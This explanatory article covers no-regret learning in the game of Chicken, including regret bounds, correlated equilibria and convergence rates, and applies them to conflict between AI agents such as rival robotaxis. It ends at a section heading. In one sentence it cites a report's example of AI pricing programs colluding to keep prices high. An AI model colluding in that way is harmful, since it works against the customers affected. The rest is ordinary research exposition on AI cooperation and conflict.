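# What equilibria no-regret AI agents reach and what that implies for the risk of conflict

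## What is a no-regret agent, and why test it on Chicken?

A no-regret agent is a program that learns from making the same kind of decision repeatedly, so that in the long run it earns about as much per round as it would have by always taking the best single action. Computer scientists and economists have worked on such learning rules since the 1950s. The rules are simple, need no model of the opponent, and have proven performance guarantees. Many of the proofs concern one agent facing an arbitrary sequence of events. When those events are the moves of other agents that learn in the same way, the agents can harm each other, and a guarantee about each agent's own earnings does not obviously limit that harm.

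Suppose two delivery robots from different firms meet every morning at a gap too narrow for both. Each can go straight or yield. If only one yields, the other gets through at once. If both yield, they lose a little time working out who goes first. If both go straight, they collide. After each meeting, both robots adjust how often they go straight, and over thousands of mornings a pattern forms, which may include many collisions or few.

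Something close to this already happens on public roads. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, describes a video in which driverless taxis from three competing companies, Zoox, Waymo and Tesla, face off in the street. Herger's explanation is that developers trained the cars to cope with erratic human drivers, and the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. The video shows only one encounter, so we can't tell from it whether the cars would learn to handle such encounters better after many of them.

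### The game

Game theorists call each morning's meeting a game, with players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. When the same players play a game many times, it is a repeated game. The game at the gap is called Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff of the agent that picks the row, and the second is the other agent's.

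| | Other goes straight | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | −L, −L | 1, −1 |
| **Yield** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player loses L in a crash, and L must be greater than 1 because otherwise crashing would be no worse than yielding alone. The worked examples use L = 10. These numbers appear in Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on how to keep powerful AI systems from ruinous conflict with one another.

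In a zero-sum game such as chess, whatever one side wins, the other loses. Chicken is a general-sum game, so one player's gain need not be the other's loss, and both can lose at once. In the table, the two payoffs add up to −20 in the crash cell and to zero in each of the other three. Only a crash lowers the pair's joint payoff, so the frequency of crashes can be calculated from the average joint payoff. An average of −0.2 per round means one crash in a hundred rounds.

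### Regret

Regret is a way of marking an agent's record after the fact. Write u(a, t) for what action a would have paid in round t, given what the other player did in that round, and a(t) for the action the agent really took. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a survey of the field, defines the average regret after n rounds as

Regret = (1/n) × [ max over a of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(a(t), t) ],

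where both sums run over all n rounds. The left-hand sum is the total of the best single action in hindsight, and the right-hand sum is what the agent earned. The usual name for this quantity is external regret, to set it apart from stricter versions. An agent is a no-regret agent if its average regret goes to zero as n grows, on every possible sequence of moves by the others.

Suppose one robot yields on a hundred mornings in a row, and the other goes straight on five of them. The first robot has earned −5. Going straight every time would have earned 95 − 50 = 45, so its average regret is 50/100 = 0.5, and a no-regret agent could not keep yielding every morning against this opponent. If the other robot instead goes straight on twenty mornings, yielding earns −20 and going straight would have earned 80 − 200 = −120, so the first robot has no regret. Always yielding and always going straight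 earn the same total when the other robot goes straight on ten of the hundred mornings.

The regret calculation holds the other player's moves fixed, so it ignores how the other player might have reacted. A robot that barged through every morning might have taught the other robot to give way, or the other might have barged back. Zero regret means only that no fixed action would have done better against the moves the other player actually made. Hartline therefore treats having no regret as a kind of lower bound on rationality, since a player who makes the best possible reply in every round has no regret, but so do many less clever players.

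No deterministic rule can meet this standard, modest as it is. Suppose an opponent can work out the agent's next move and copies it. If the agent goes straight in a share f of the rounds, it crashes in each of those rounds and averages −10f. Against the same moves by the opponent, always yielding would have averaged −f, and always going straight would have averaged 1 − 11f. The agent's regret is therefore the larger of 9f and 1 − f, which is never below 0.9. Hartline proves the general version with payoffs of 0 and 1, where such an opponent can always force a regret of at least one half. The definition of a no-regret agent allows for opponents this reckless with their own payoffs. An agent can meet the standard by randomising.

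### Exponential weights

The standard rule for randomising is exponential weights, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, which goes back to papers of the 1990s.

1. For each action a, add up U(a), the total that this action would have earned over all past rounds.
2. Give the action the weight exp(η × U(a)), where η (eta) is a positive number, the step size or learning rate.
3. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
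4. Observe what the other player did, update the totals and start again.

Actions that have done well so far become more likely, and no action's probability ever reaches zero. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand for L = 10, η = 0.1 and an opponent that yields, goes straight, then yields again.

| | U(straight) | U(yield) | Weight of straight | Weight of yield | Chance of going straight next |
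|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Other yields | 1 | 0 | 1.105 | 1 | 52.5% |
| Other goes straight | −9 | −1 | 0.407 | 0.905 | 31.0% |
| Other yields | −8 | −1 | 0.449 | 0.905 | 33.2% |

Only the gap between the totals for going straight and yielding matters. Going straight gains 1 point on yielding in each round where the other player yields and loses 9 in each round where the other goes straight, so it takes nine rounds of the first kind to offset one of the second. The agent learns from the second round whether or not it crashed, because it can see what going straight would have scored.

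How did the agent do? Its expected earnings were 0.5 in the first round, −5.72 in the second and 0.31 in the third, or −4.91 altogether. Yielding throughout would have earned −1. That is a regret of 1.3 per round, which is poor, but three rounds are nothing. Hartline gives the guarantee for the long run. If the payoffs span a range of h, there are k actions, and the designer tunes the learning rate to the number of rounds n, then the expected average regret is at most

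2h × √((ln k)/n).

The bound comes from balancing two sources of regret. Hartline writes the learning rate as ε, where a payoff equal to the full range h multiplies an action's weight by 1 + ε; in the notation above, η = ln(1 + ε)/h. A large ε makes the agent overreact to noise, which adds at most εhn to its regret over n rounds. If ε is small, the agent is slow to find the good action, and this adds at most (h/ε) × ln k. The two limits are equal when ε = √((ln k)/n), and adding them and dividing by n gives the bound.

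In Chicken with L = 10, the payoffs run from −10 to 1, so h = 11, and k = 2. The bound is then about 18.3/√n, which is 1.8 per round for 100 rounds, 0.18 for 10,000 and 0.018 for a million. A regret of 1.8 is nearly the difference between winning and being the only one to yield, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing over 100 rounds. The robots would have to meet about 33,500 times to bring the bound down to 0.1 per round. These are upper limits that hold even against the worst possible opponent, and actual regret will often be lower. But the tuned rule also learns slowly, because the right η for 10,000 rounds is about 0.00075, less than a hundredth of the value in the table.

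All this assumes that the agent can tell what payoff the other action would have given. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it chose can still reach zero regret in the long run, but it needs more rounds. It tries every action now and then, and divides each payoff it observes by the probability with which it chose that action, so that its estimates are right on average. The best bound that Hartline reports for this kind of agent is 2.63h × √((k ln k)/n). For 10,000 rounds of Chicken, that is 0.34, compared with 0.18 for an agent that can tell what both actions would have given.

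### Three Nash equilibria

The classical way to predict play in a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of independent strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In Chicken's two pure equilibria, one player goes straight and the other yields. The player going straight already gets the best payoff in the table, and the player yielding would crash by switching. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could go straight and earn 1 instead of 0. A crash is not one either, because either player could yield and lose 1 instead of 10. Neither pure equilibrium involves a crash, and each player prefers the one in which the other yields.

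There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the other player goes straight with probability q. Then

- going straight earns (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − q − qL on average;
- yielding earns (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q.

A player is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens when qL = 1. So in the mixed equilibrium each player goes straight with probability 1/L. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for all symmetric games with two actions, and it produces the same probability. The advantage of going straight when the other player yields is 1, and the advantage of yielding when the other goes straight is L − 1. The probability of going straight is the first advantage divided by the sum of both, or 1/L.

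Since the players randomise independently, both go straight with probability 1/L × 1/L = 1/L², which is 1 in 100 for L = 10. Each player's expected payoff is −1/L per round, here −0.1, which is worse than the 0 they would get by both yielding every time. As L grows, crashes do more damage but become rare enough in this equilibrium that the expected loss falls. With L = 100, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss is 0.01 per round. Learning agents may not show this restraint.

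With exponential weights, 1/L is also the rate of going straight by the opponent at which the agent's weights don't drift either way on average, because yielding and going straight then have equal totals. In the example, that rate was one in ten. If the opponent goes straight less often, the agent drifts towards going straight, and if more often, towards yielding.

Learning agents will not necessarily reach a pair of strategies just because it is an equilibrium. Hartline notes that nobody has a fast method for computing a Nash equilibrium in two-player games in general, and that none exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory. If a computer with full knowledge of the game cannot reliably find one in reasonable time, simple learning rules cannot be expected to find one quickly in every game. Chicken is small enough that its equilibria are easy to compute, but the general theorems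 on no-regret agents guarantee only looser kinds of equilibrium, called correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium, in which one player's moves may depend statistically on the other's.

### Why researchers on AI conflict use Chicken

Chicken is a more informative test than the two other classic games Clifton compares it with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. With Clifton's payoffs, defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, so an agent's regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret agent must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely, so testing one on this game would reveal little. In the Stag Hunt, both players like the same outcome best and need only trust each other to go for it. Chicken has two stable outcomes without a crash, its pure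 equilibria, but the players disagree about which they want. They can crash if they play the mixed equilibrium, or if each plays its part in a different pure equilibrium. What happens depends on how the agents learn and where they start.

Clifton applies Chicken to a conflict in which two AI systems, or the people who oversee them, want the same prize. Each can commit in advance to carrying out a damaging threat unless the other gives up the prize. Committing corresponds to going straight, and not committing corresponds to yielding. If only one side commits, it wins. If both commit at the same time, both must carry out their threats, which corresponds to the crash. The danger grows because committing first is an advantage. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first. Clifton discusses this dynamic as a commitment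 race. Transparency can reduce or increase the danger. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice the rival building a doomsday device, and can avoid building its own at the same moment. But transparency also gives each side more reason to commit, because a commitment has little influence on a rival who can't see it.

Clifton also tentatively suggests that the mixed-equilibrium payoff is a reasonable estimate of what players can expect from such a contest before it starts. If so, each side should accept any division of the prize that gives it more than that. With L = 10, the contest is worth −0.1 to each side, and both would prefer a great many divisions to it, but they still have to settle on the same one.

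*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that others don't want, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. The report illustrates miscoordination with a simulation in which two language models shared the goal of clearing a path for emergency vehicles. When one model had been trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, they failed in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but conflict may get worse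 as the systems become more capable, because their interests still clash.

They define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be improved for one player without making another worse off. In Chicken, only the crash fits this definition, so counting crashes is the same as counting conflicts.

Real cases are harder to sort. Hammond and colleagues class two self-driving cars on one road as having nearly identical goals, since a collision would harm both far more than getting ahead would help either. This is surely right for three cars with one owner, who has no reason to care which goes first. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* covers such a case from December 2025, in which three Waymos blocked a street and, to a bystander filming them, seemed to have hit each other. Rival companies have a weak reason to care, and making a crash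 worse does not remove it. Whether L is 10 or 1,000, each player's payoff is 2 higher when the other yields than when it yields itself. In threats between states or between powerful AI systems, the dispute may be entirely about who wins and who yields.

The game's simplicity limits how well it represents real conflict, as Clifton acknowledges. States on the brink of war negotiate, watch each other, and hold private information about their own strength, which gives them reason to bluff. In the plain version of Chicken, the payoffs are common knowledge, so there is nothing to bluff about. Each agent also has a principal, the person or organisation that chose to deploy it, and a principal may prefer an agent that does not learn to yield.

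## Which equilibria does no-regret play reach on average?

Suppose the two firms put a traffic light at the narrow gap. Each morning it shows green to one robot, chosen with equal probability, and red to the other. Obeying the light always means playing one of Chicken's two pure Nash equilibria, so neither robot gains by disobeying. The robots never crash, and each averages 0 per round, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. But the arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium, because the robots' moves are not independent, since each goes straight exactly when the other yields.

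### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, introduced the general concept in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions in which no player, told its own part, gains by playing something else. Write p(a, c) for the probability that a player's part is a while the other player's is c, and u(a, c) for what the player then earns. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for each player, every action a and every replacement b,

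Σ over c of p(a, c) × [u(a, c) − u(b, c)] ≥ 0.

With more than two players, c stands for the joint action of all the others. In Chicken with L = 10, each player has two such conditions:

- when told to go straight, it must not prefer to yield: p(straight, yield) ≥ 9 × p(straight, straight);
- when told to yield, it must not prefer to go straight: 9 × p(yield, straight) ≥ p(yield, yield).

The light at the gap meets both conditions, and would still meet them if it sometimes showed red to both robots. Suppose it does so on nine mornings out of eleven, and gives each robot a green light on one of the other two. A robot with a red light then knows that the other has green with probability 1/10, which is exactly the probability that makes going straight and yielding equally good. If the light showed red to both any more often, a robot with a red light would do better to go straight.

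Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial described a looser concept in 1978. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by committing to one fixed action before hearing its part. There is one condition for each player and each fixed action b:

Σ over a and c of p(a, c) × [u(a, c) − u(b, c)] ≥ 0.

A robot that obeys the original light gets 0 on average. It would average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 if it ignored the light and always went straight, and −0.5 if it always yielded, so the light passes this test too.

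Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because summing the correlated conditions for a given b over all actions a gives the coarse condition for b. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, so p(a, c) is the probability of a times the probability of c. The correlated condition then requires that the probability of a, multiplied by how much more a earns than b against the other player's strategy, is not negative. This holds because any action played with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium is a best reply.

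The conditions are linear in p, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. For example, the traffic light is the average of Chicken's two pure Nash equilibria. Hartline points out that a linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium quickly, even in games where finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable.

Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors shows that the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be strictly larger than the set of correlated equilibria. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie −6 for both players. A mediator tosses a coin to decide which player is assigned scissors and which paper. Both players average 0 if they follow their assignments. Against an opponent who does so, always playing rock would also average 0, always playing paper −3.5 and always playing scissors −2.5. Neither player gains by committing to one move before hearing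 the assignment, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player assigned paper knows that the other has scissors and would do better by playing rock.

### From regret to equilibrium

The robots have no traffic light, but the record of their past meetings can stand in for one. Imagine a mediator who picks one of the first n rounds at random and tells each player to do what it did in that round. The mediator is then drawing from the distribution p(a, c) that gives the share of rounds in which the player chose a and the other chose c. By committing to a fixed action b instead, the player would gain

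Σ p(a, c) × [u(b, c) − u(a, c)] = (1/n) × Σ [u(b, t) − u(a(t), t)],

where the left-hand sum runs over pairs of actions and the right-hand sum over rounds. The two sides are equal because they add up the same numbers, grouped differently. The largest value of the right-hand side over all b is the player's average regret. So if every player's average regret is at most ε, no coarse condition fails by more than ε. As the regrets go to zero, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. That is the whole proof.

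To get into the smaller set, the players need a stricter kind of regret. Swap regret is how much more an agent would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was used, with the best substitute for those rounds:

Swap regret = (1/n) × Σ over a of [ max over b of Σ (u(b, t) − u(a, t)) ],

where the inner sum includes only the rounds in which the agent played a. If two players alternate between the coin toss's two outcomes in rock-paper-scissors, both have an external regret of zero. But each could have turned a loss into a win in half the rounds by playing rock instead of paper, so the swap regret is 1 per round.

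The second theorem follows from splitting the equation above by the action played. The gain from replacing a with b in the rounds where the player chose a equals the amount by which the record violates the correlated condition for a and b. So if every player's swap regret vanishes, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, gave learning rules that achieve this.

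Players who randomise independently in every round can still end up correlated on average, because their strategies change over time and the average of many independent distributions need not be independent. If one robot goes straight for the first half of the year while the other yields, and they switch roles for the second half, the year's record has the same mix of outcomes as the traffic light's.

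Neither theorem requires the players to run the same rule, know each other's payoffs or want to coordinate. Each player only needs to have vanishing regret, so the theorems can cover robots from rival firms. But they describe only the record of play, and current play may keep cycling. They also don't single out one equilibrium from the set, which in Chicken includes the traffic-light equilibrium, both pure equilibria, the mixed one and many others.

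### Regret matching

As Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games*, driving external regret to zero, as exponential weights does, is not enough to guarantee a correlated equilibrium in general. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure (2000), each player keeps a separate tally for each pair of actions. After playing a, the player calculates how much more it would have earned by playing b in every past round in which it played a. If that gain is positive, the player switches to b with a probability proportional to it, and otherwise repeats a. If every player follows this procedure, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

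The basic version of regret matching aims only at external regret. For each action, the agent adds up R(a), the amount by which a would have outperformed the agent's actual mixed strategies so far. It then plays each action with probability proportional to R(a), counting negative values as zero. Take the earlier sequence in which the other robot yields, goes straight and yields again:

| | R(straight) | R(yield) | Chance of going straight next |
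|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Other yields | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| Other goes straight | 0.5 | 8.5 | 5.6% |
| Other yields | 1.44 | 8.44 | 14.6% |

On the same sequence, exponential weights moved the probability of going straight from 50% to 52.5% and then to 31%. Regret matching has no learning rate to damp its changes, so it goes straight with certainty after the other robot yields on a single morning. After the crash that follows, it almost always yields.

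The long-run guarantee has a short proof. Let S be the sum of the squares of all positive R(a), and let r(a) be the amount that one more round adds to R(a). The new S is at most the sum of (R(a) + r(a))², with negative R(a) counted as zero. The cross terms in this sum add up to zero, because the agent plays each action in proportion to its positive R(a), and the average of r(a) weighted by the agent's strategy is zero. So S grows in each round by at most the sum of r(a)², which is at most kh² for k actions and payoffs with a range of h. After n rounds S is at most nkh², so no R(a) can exceed h√(kn), and the average regret is at most h√(k/n). For 10,000 rounds of Chicken this bound is 0.16, slightly lower than the 0.18 for exponential weights.

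### Turning external regret into swap regret

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build a rule with no swap regret out of any rule with no external regret. Hartline sets out the construction in this form:

1. Run k copies of the no-regret rule, one for each action. Copy a handles the rounds in which the agent plays a.
2. In each round, collect from every copy its proposed probabilities for all k actions.
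3. Find probabilities α that reproduce themselves: if the agent picks a copy according to α and then an action from that copy's proposal, it ends up playing each action a with probability α(a).
4. Draw an action from α, observe the payoffs, and pass them to each copy a after multiplying them by α(a).

Suppose that in Chicken the copy for going straight proposes going straight with probability 0.6, while the copy for yielding proposes it with probability 0.1. Step 3 then has the solution α(straight) = 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. A solution always exists, because α is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

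Step 3 lets the agent treat each action as if the copy for that action had chosen it. Let r be the bound on each copy's average regret. On its share of the payoffs, copy a then earns at least as much as any fixed substitute b would have earned, minus r. The copies' earnings add up to the agent's earnings because α reproduces itself. Choosing a substitute for each copy defines a swap, so the agent's swap regret is at most k × r. Hartline reports that, with exponential weights as the base rule, a more careful choice of copies improves the bound to 2h × √((k ln k)/n), which is √k times the bound for external regret. For 10,000 rounds of Chicken, the improved bound is 0.26.

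### With two actions the two sets coincide

In Chicken, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the correlated equilibria. Committing to yield changes only the rounds in which the player went straight, because it already yielded in the others. The gain from always yielding therefore equals the gain from swapping "straight" for "yield", so the coarse condition for yielding is the same inequality as the correlated condition for that swap. The same reasoning applies to committing to go straight. In any game where every player has only two actions, every coarse correlated equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, however many players there are.

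When each player has only two actions, swap regret can be up to twice as large as external regret, because it adds up the gains from both swaps. An agent running plain exponential weights in Chicken therefore already has vanishing swap regret, and a firm that replaces it with a Blum–Mansour rule rules out no additional long-run patterns of crashes. The sets of correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can differ only when some player has a third action, such as slowing down. In some such games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can put weight on dominated actions.

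### How fast the record converges

The record's gap is the largest amount by which any equilibrium condition fails. By the theorems above, the gap equals the largest average regret among the players, or zero if no player has positive regret. It therefore shrinks like 1/√n when the players use exponential weights.

No rule can beat this rate against an opponent that knows the rule and picks every move to exploit it. But other learners are less hostile, and if they change their strategies only gradually, the last round's payoffs predict the next round's well. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the most recent payoffs twice when it computes the weights. In the example with η = 0.1, a robot's chance of going straight after the other robot has done so falls to 15%, compared with 31% under plain exponential weights.

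Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, give a bound from this line of research that shows when optimism helps. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and η of at most 1/8, the total regret over all rounds is at most

(ln k)/η + (2η/3) × D − (η/3) × V.

Here V is the sum over rounds of the variance, under the agent's current strategy, of the previous round's payoffs across its actions. D is the same sum for the change in payoffs from one round to the next. If D stays below half of V plus a constant, the last two terms cannot grow, so the total regret stays below a fixed number and the average regret falls like 1/n.

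It took more than a decade to show that this happens in every game. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015 that when all players use optimistic rules, each player's total regret grows no faster than n^(1/4), so the gap falls like 1/n^(3/4). They could also keep the sum of all players' regrets below a constant, but that doesn't keep each player's regret below a constant. As *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026), by Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, explains, one player's negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. Negative regret is not unusual. The robots that swapped roles halfway through the year each had a regret of −0.5 per round, because they averaged 0 while the best fixed action, always yielding, would have averaged −0.5.

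Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023, first presented in 2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, bounded each player's own total regret under Optimistic Hedge by a multiple of (log n)⁴. They also cite a result by Chen and Peng that plain Hedge can have regret of order √n even with two players and two actions each, so the slower growth depends on optimism. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, reduced the growth to log n by making a player learn more slowly when its regret is very negative, which means it is doing well. Slowing down keeps that player's strategy predictable for the others and limits how much negative regret can build up.

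Regret bounds lost their last dependence on n in August and September 2026. Liu and colleagues, and independently Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, kept every player's total regret below a constant by extrapolating from several past rounds instead of one. In Abbadi and colleagues' rule, the order of the forecast is one more than the number of players, and the constant grows with the cube of the number of players. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) also achieves constant regret, but with a one-step forecast. Its rule is a form of regret matching in which the last round's result multiplies each action's weight. For m players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the rule keeps each player's total regret below 96√m × (2 + log k).

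In Chicken, after rescaling for the payoff range of 11, that constant is about 4,000. The total bound for exponential weights is 18.3√n, which reaches 4,000 after about 48,000 meetings. An operator who cares about a shorter period than that gets a better guarantee from exponential weights, even though the new rule has the faster rate. After a million meetings, the new rule's gap is at most 0.004, compared with 0.018 for exponential weights. These are worst-case bounds, and both rules may well perform better.

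*A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Junsoo Ha, 2026) proves that plain Optimistic Hedge also has constant regret, but the proof gives no way to compute the constant. Dagan and colleagues then found that the constant depends heavily on the number of players. With two players, a suitable learning rate keeps the regret below a multiple of k log k. For three players, they construct games in which one player's regret is exponential in k or, unless the learning rate is tiny, grows in proportion to n. In these games, two players fall into a cycle that repeats every four rounds. The third player, whose payoffs depend on theirs, keeps forecasting the next round from one that is out of step with it. The third player's average regret then stays positive forever, so the record of play never reaches the coarse correlated set.

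This is the one result in the series that should worry an engineer, because the guarantee fails even though all three players run a standard rule exactly as intended. The construction needs more than 150 actions per player, so it does not apply to three robots that can only go straight or yield. Ha and Luo (2026) remedy the failure in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* by shrinking each player's learning rate as a smoothed version of its regret moves away from zero in either direction, which lowers the bound to 5120√m × log k. For Chicken the total is about 55,000, which exponential weights would not reach until roughly nine million meetings.

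Bounds on swap regret have fallen in a similar way. Anagnostides and colleagues proved a bound of order (log n)⁴ in 2021 by using Optimistic Hedge as the base rule in the Blum–Mansour construction, and Tung Mai proved a constant bound in September 2026. Most of these rules must be given the range of the payoffs in advance, which in Chicken depends on how bad a crash is. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), by Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, gives a rule that doesn't need the range and still has swap regret of order log n.

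The table shows the gap after n rounds, leaving out factors that depend on the size of the game.

| Learning rule | Regret it controls | Set the record approaches | Gap after n rounds | What the others must run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | External | Coarse correlated | 1/√n | Any no-regret rule |
| Basic regret matching | External | Coarse correlated | 1/√n | Any no-regret rule |
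| Blum–Mansour with exponential weights (2007) | Swap | Correlated | 1/√n | Any no-swap-regret rule |
| Optimistic rules (2015) | External | Coarse correlated | 1/n^(3/4) | The same kind of rule |
| Optimistic Hedge (2021) | External | Coarse correlated | (log n)⁴/n | The same rule |
| Blum–Mansour with Optimistic Hedge (2021) | Swap | Correlated | (log n)⁴/n | The same rule |
| Cautious optimism (2025) | External | Coarse correlated | (log n)/n | The same rule |
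| Constant-regret rules (August to November 2026) | External | Coarse correlated | 1/n | The same rule |
| Mai's constant-regret rule (September 2026) | Swap | Correlated | 1/n | The same rule |
| Swap-regret rules for many actions (2024) | Swap | Correlated | (log log n)/(log n) | Any no-swap-regret rule |

### Who has to run the same rule

Every rate faster than 1/√n in the table assumes that all players run the same kind of rule, usually with matching learning rates. Against players using other rules, an agent can be sure of no better than the ordinary 1/√n rate, and not every fast rule guarantees even that. Ha and Luo prove that their rule keeps total regret within order √(n log k) whatever the other players do. Soleymani and Piliouras add a safeguard that lowers the learning rate when payoffs become erratic and never triggers when everyone runs their rule. But they list no guarantee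 against arbitrary opponents for the rule of Liu and colleagues.

Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights, a rule from 2022, is an extreme case. According to Soleymani and colleagues, its players spend most rounds signalling to one another through their moves to work out jointly what to play, and they act on the result only in rounds agreed beforehand. The scheme breaks down if one player starts a round late, and rival delivery firms are unlikely to arrange such a scheme in the first place.

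The fast rates also assume that each player observes its exact expected payoffs, which real robots would find hard to do. In Chicken, each robot would have to see the probability with which the other was going to go straight. A robot that sees only the other's move gets a noisy estimate of its expected payoffs, and this noise averages out no faster than 1/√n. That makes 1/√n the realistic rate for agents from different makers that watch each other's moves. A faster rule brings the record close to the equilibrium set sooner but does not make the set smaller, so if the set contains crashes, the agents may reach them sooner.

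### Many actions

The Blum–Mansour construction becomes impractical when there are many actions. For example, an agent that makes twenty yes-or-no decisions in each round and treats every complete plan as one action has 2²⁰ actions, or about a million. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, exponential weights guarantees an external regret of at most 0.1 after about 5,500 rounds, because its bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions. The improved Blum–Mansour bound guarantees a swap regret of at most 0.1 only after 5.8 billion rounds.

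Two groups published rules in 2024 that avoid this: Yuval Dagan with three co-authors, and Binghui Peng with Aviad Rubinstein. The number of rounds their rules need also depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm. However, *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes that it is exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the swap regret to be reached. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) gives the form of the bound as (C log k/ε²)^(C/ε) for some constant C. Even if C were only 1, the agent with twenty decisions would need about 10³¹ rounds to reach a swap regret of 0.1, far more than with Blum–Mansour. With a thousand decisions, it would need about 10⁴⁸ rounds with the new rules and more than 10³⁰⁰ with Blum–Mansour, both more than any agent will ever play.

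So on realistic timescales, theory supports predicting correlated equilibrium only for agents with few options, and coarse correlated equilibrium for agents with many.

### Games with several moves

In a real encounter at the gap, each robot can slow down, edge forward, watch what the other does and react, rather than making one simultaneous choice. Game theorists call a game with a sequence of moves an extensive-form game. A strategy in such a game is a plan for every situation a player might face, so the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Pollatos and Marchesi cite a proof that reducing full swap regret to modest levels in these games can take more than any polynomial number of rounds.

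Researchers have therefore looked for equilibrium concepts in between. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined in 2008, a mediator reveals each recommendation only when the player reaches the point where it applies. The matching form of regret is measured against trigger deviations, in which the player obeys until it receives one particular recommendation at one particular point, then follows a fixed plan of its own. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) gave learning rules that shrink the gap to equilibrium at a rate of 1/n^(3/4) when all players use them, and work published the following year improved this to (log n)/n.

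Pollatos and Marchesi show that a player with zero trigger regret can still gain by deviating in other ways. In their example, taken from earlier work, a student who is either good or bad sends one of two signals to a professor, and the professor accepts only the signal that the mediator recommends to good students. A bad student hears only the recommendation for bad students, which matches the accepted signal half the time. Obeying it and switching to the other signal both succeed with probability 1/2, so no trigger deviation helps. But a bad student who could ask the mediator what it would recommend to a good student could send that signal and always be accepted. Over repeated play, the student's trigger regret is zero, but asking this question would raise the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5.

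Pollatos and Marchesi's rule guards against all of these richer deviations, which they call linear deviations. When every player uses it, the gap falls like (log n)/n, and the computation in each round stays manageable even though the number of plans is exponential. The resulting set of equilibria can be strictly smaller than the set defined by trigger deviations. The guarantee that a no-regret rule gives in a game with several moves therefore depends on which deviations the designer chooses to measure regret against.

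Multi-agent reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov game, in which the players' actions also change the state of the world and therefore the game they play next. Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) obtained convergence rates close to 1/n for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games when all agents run the same optimistic rule. The agents can look up, in every state, the expected value of each action they might have taken. The equilibrium they reach is a joint policy assembled from the whole course of learning. To carry it out, the agents need a common random seed so that they all draw from the same stage of learning at the same time. Somebody has to supply that seed, and rival firms would have to agree to use it.

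## Does play settle down from one round to the next?

The theorems on regret establish only time-average convergence, which means that the record of all past play approaches a set of equilibria, even if current play keeps changing. For example, two robots whose record matches a traffic light may have swapped roles every morning, or only once in the middle of the year. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, in which the strategies used in the current round approach an equilibrium. Guarantees of it are much rarer, and Wang and colleagues note that most results on the question are negative.

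### A cycle with a well-behaved average

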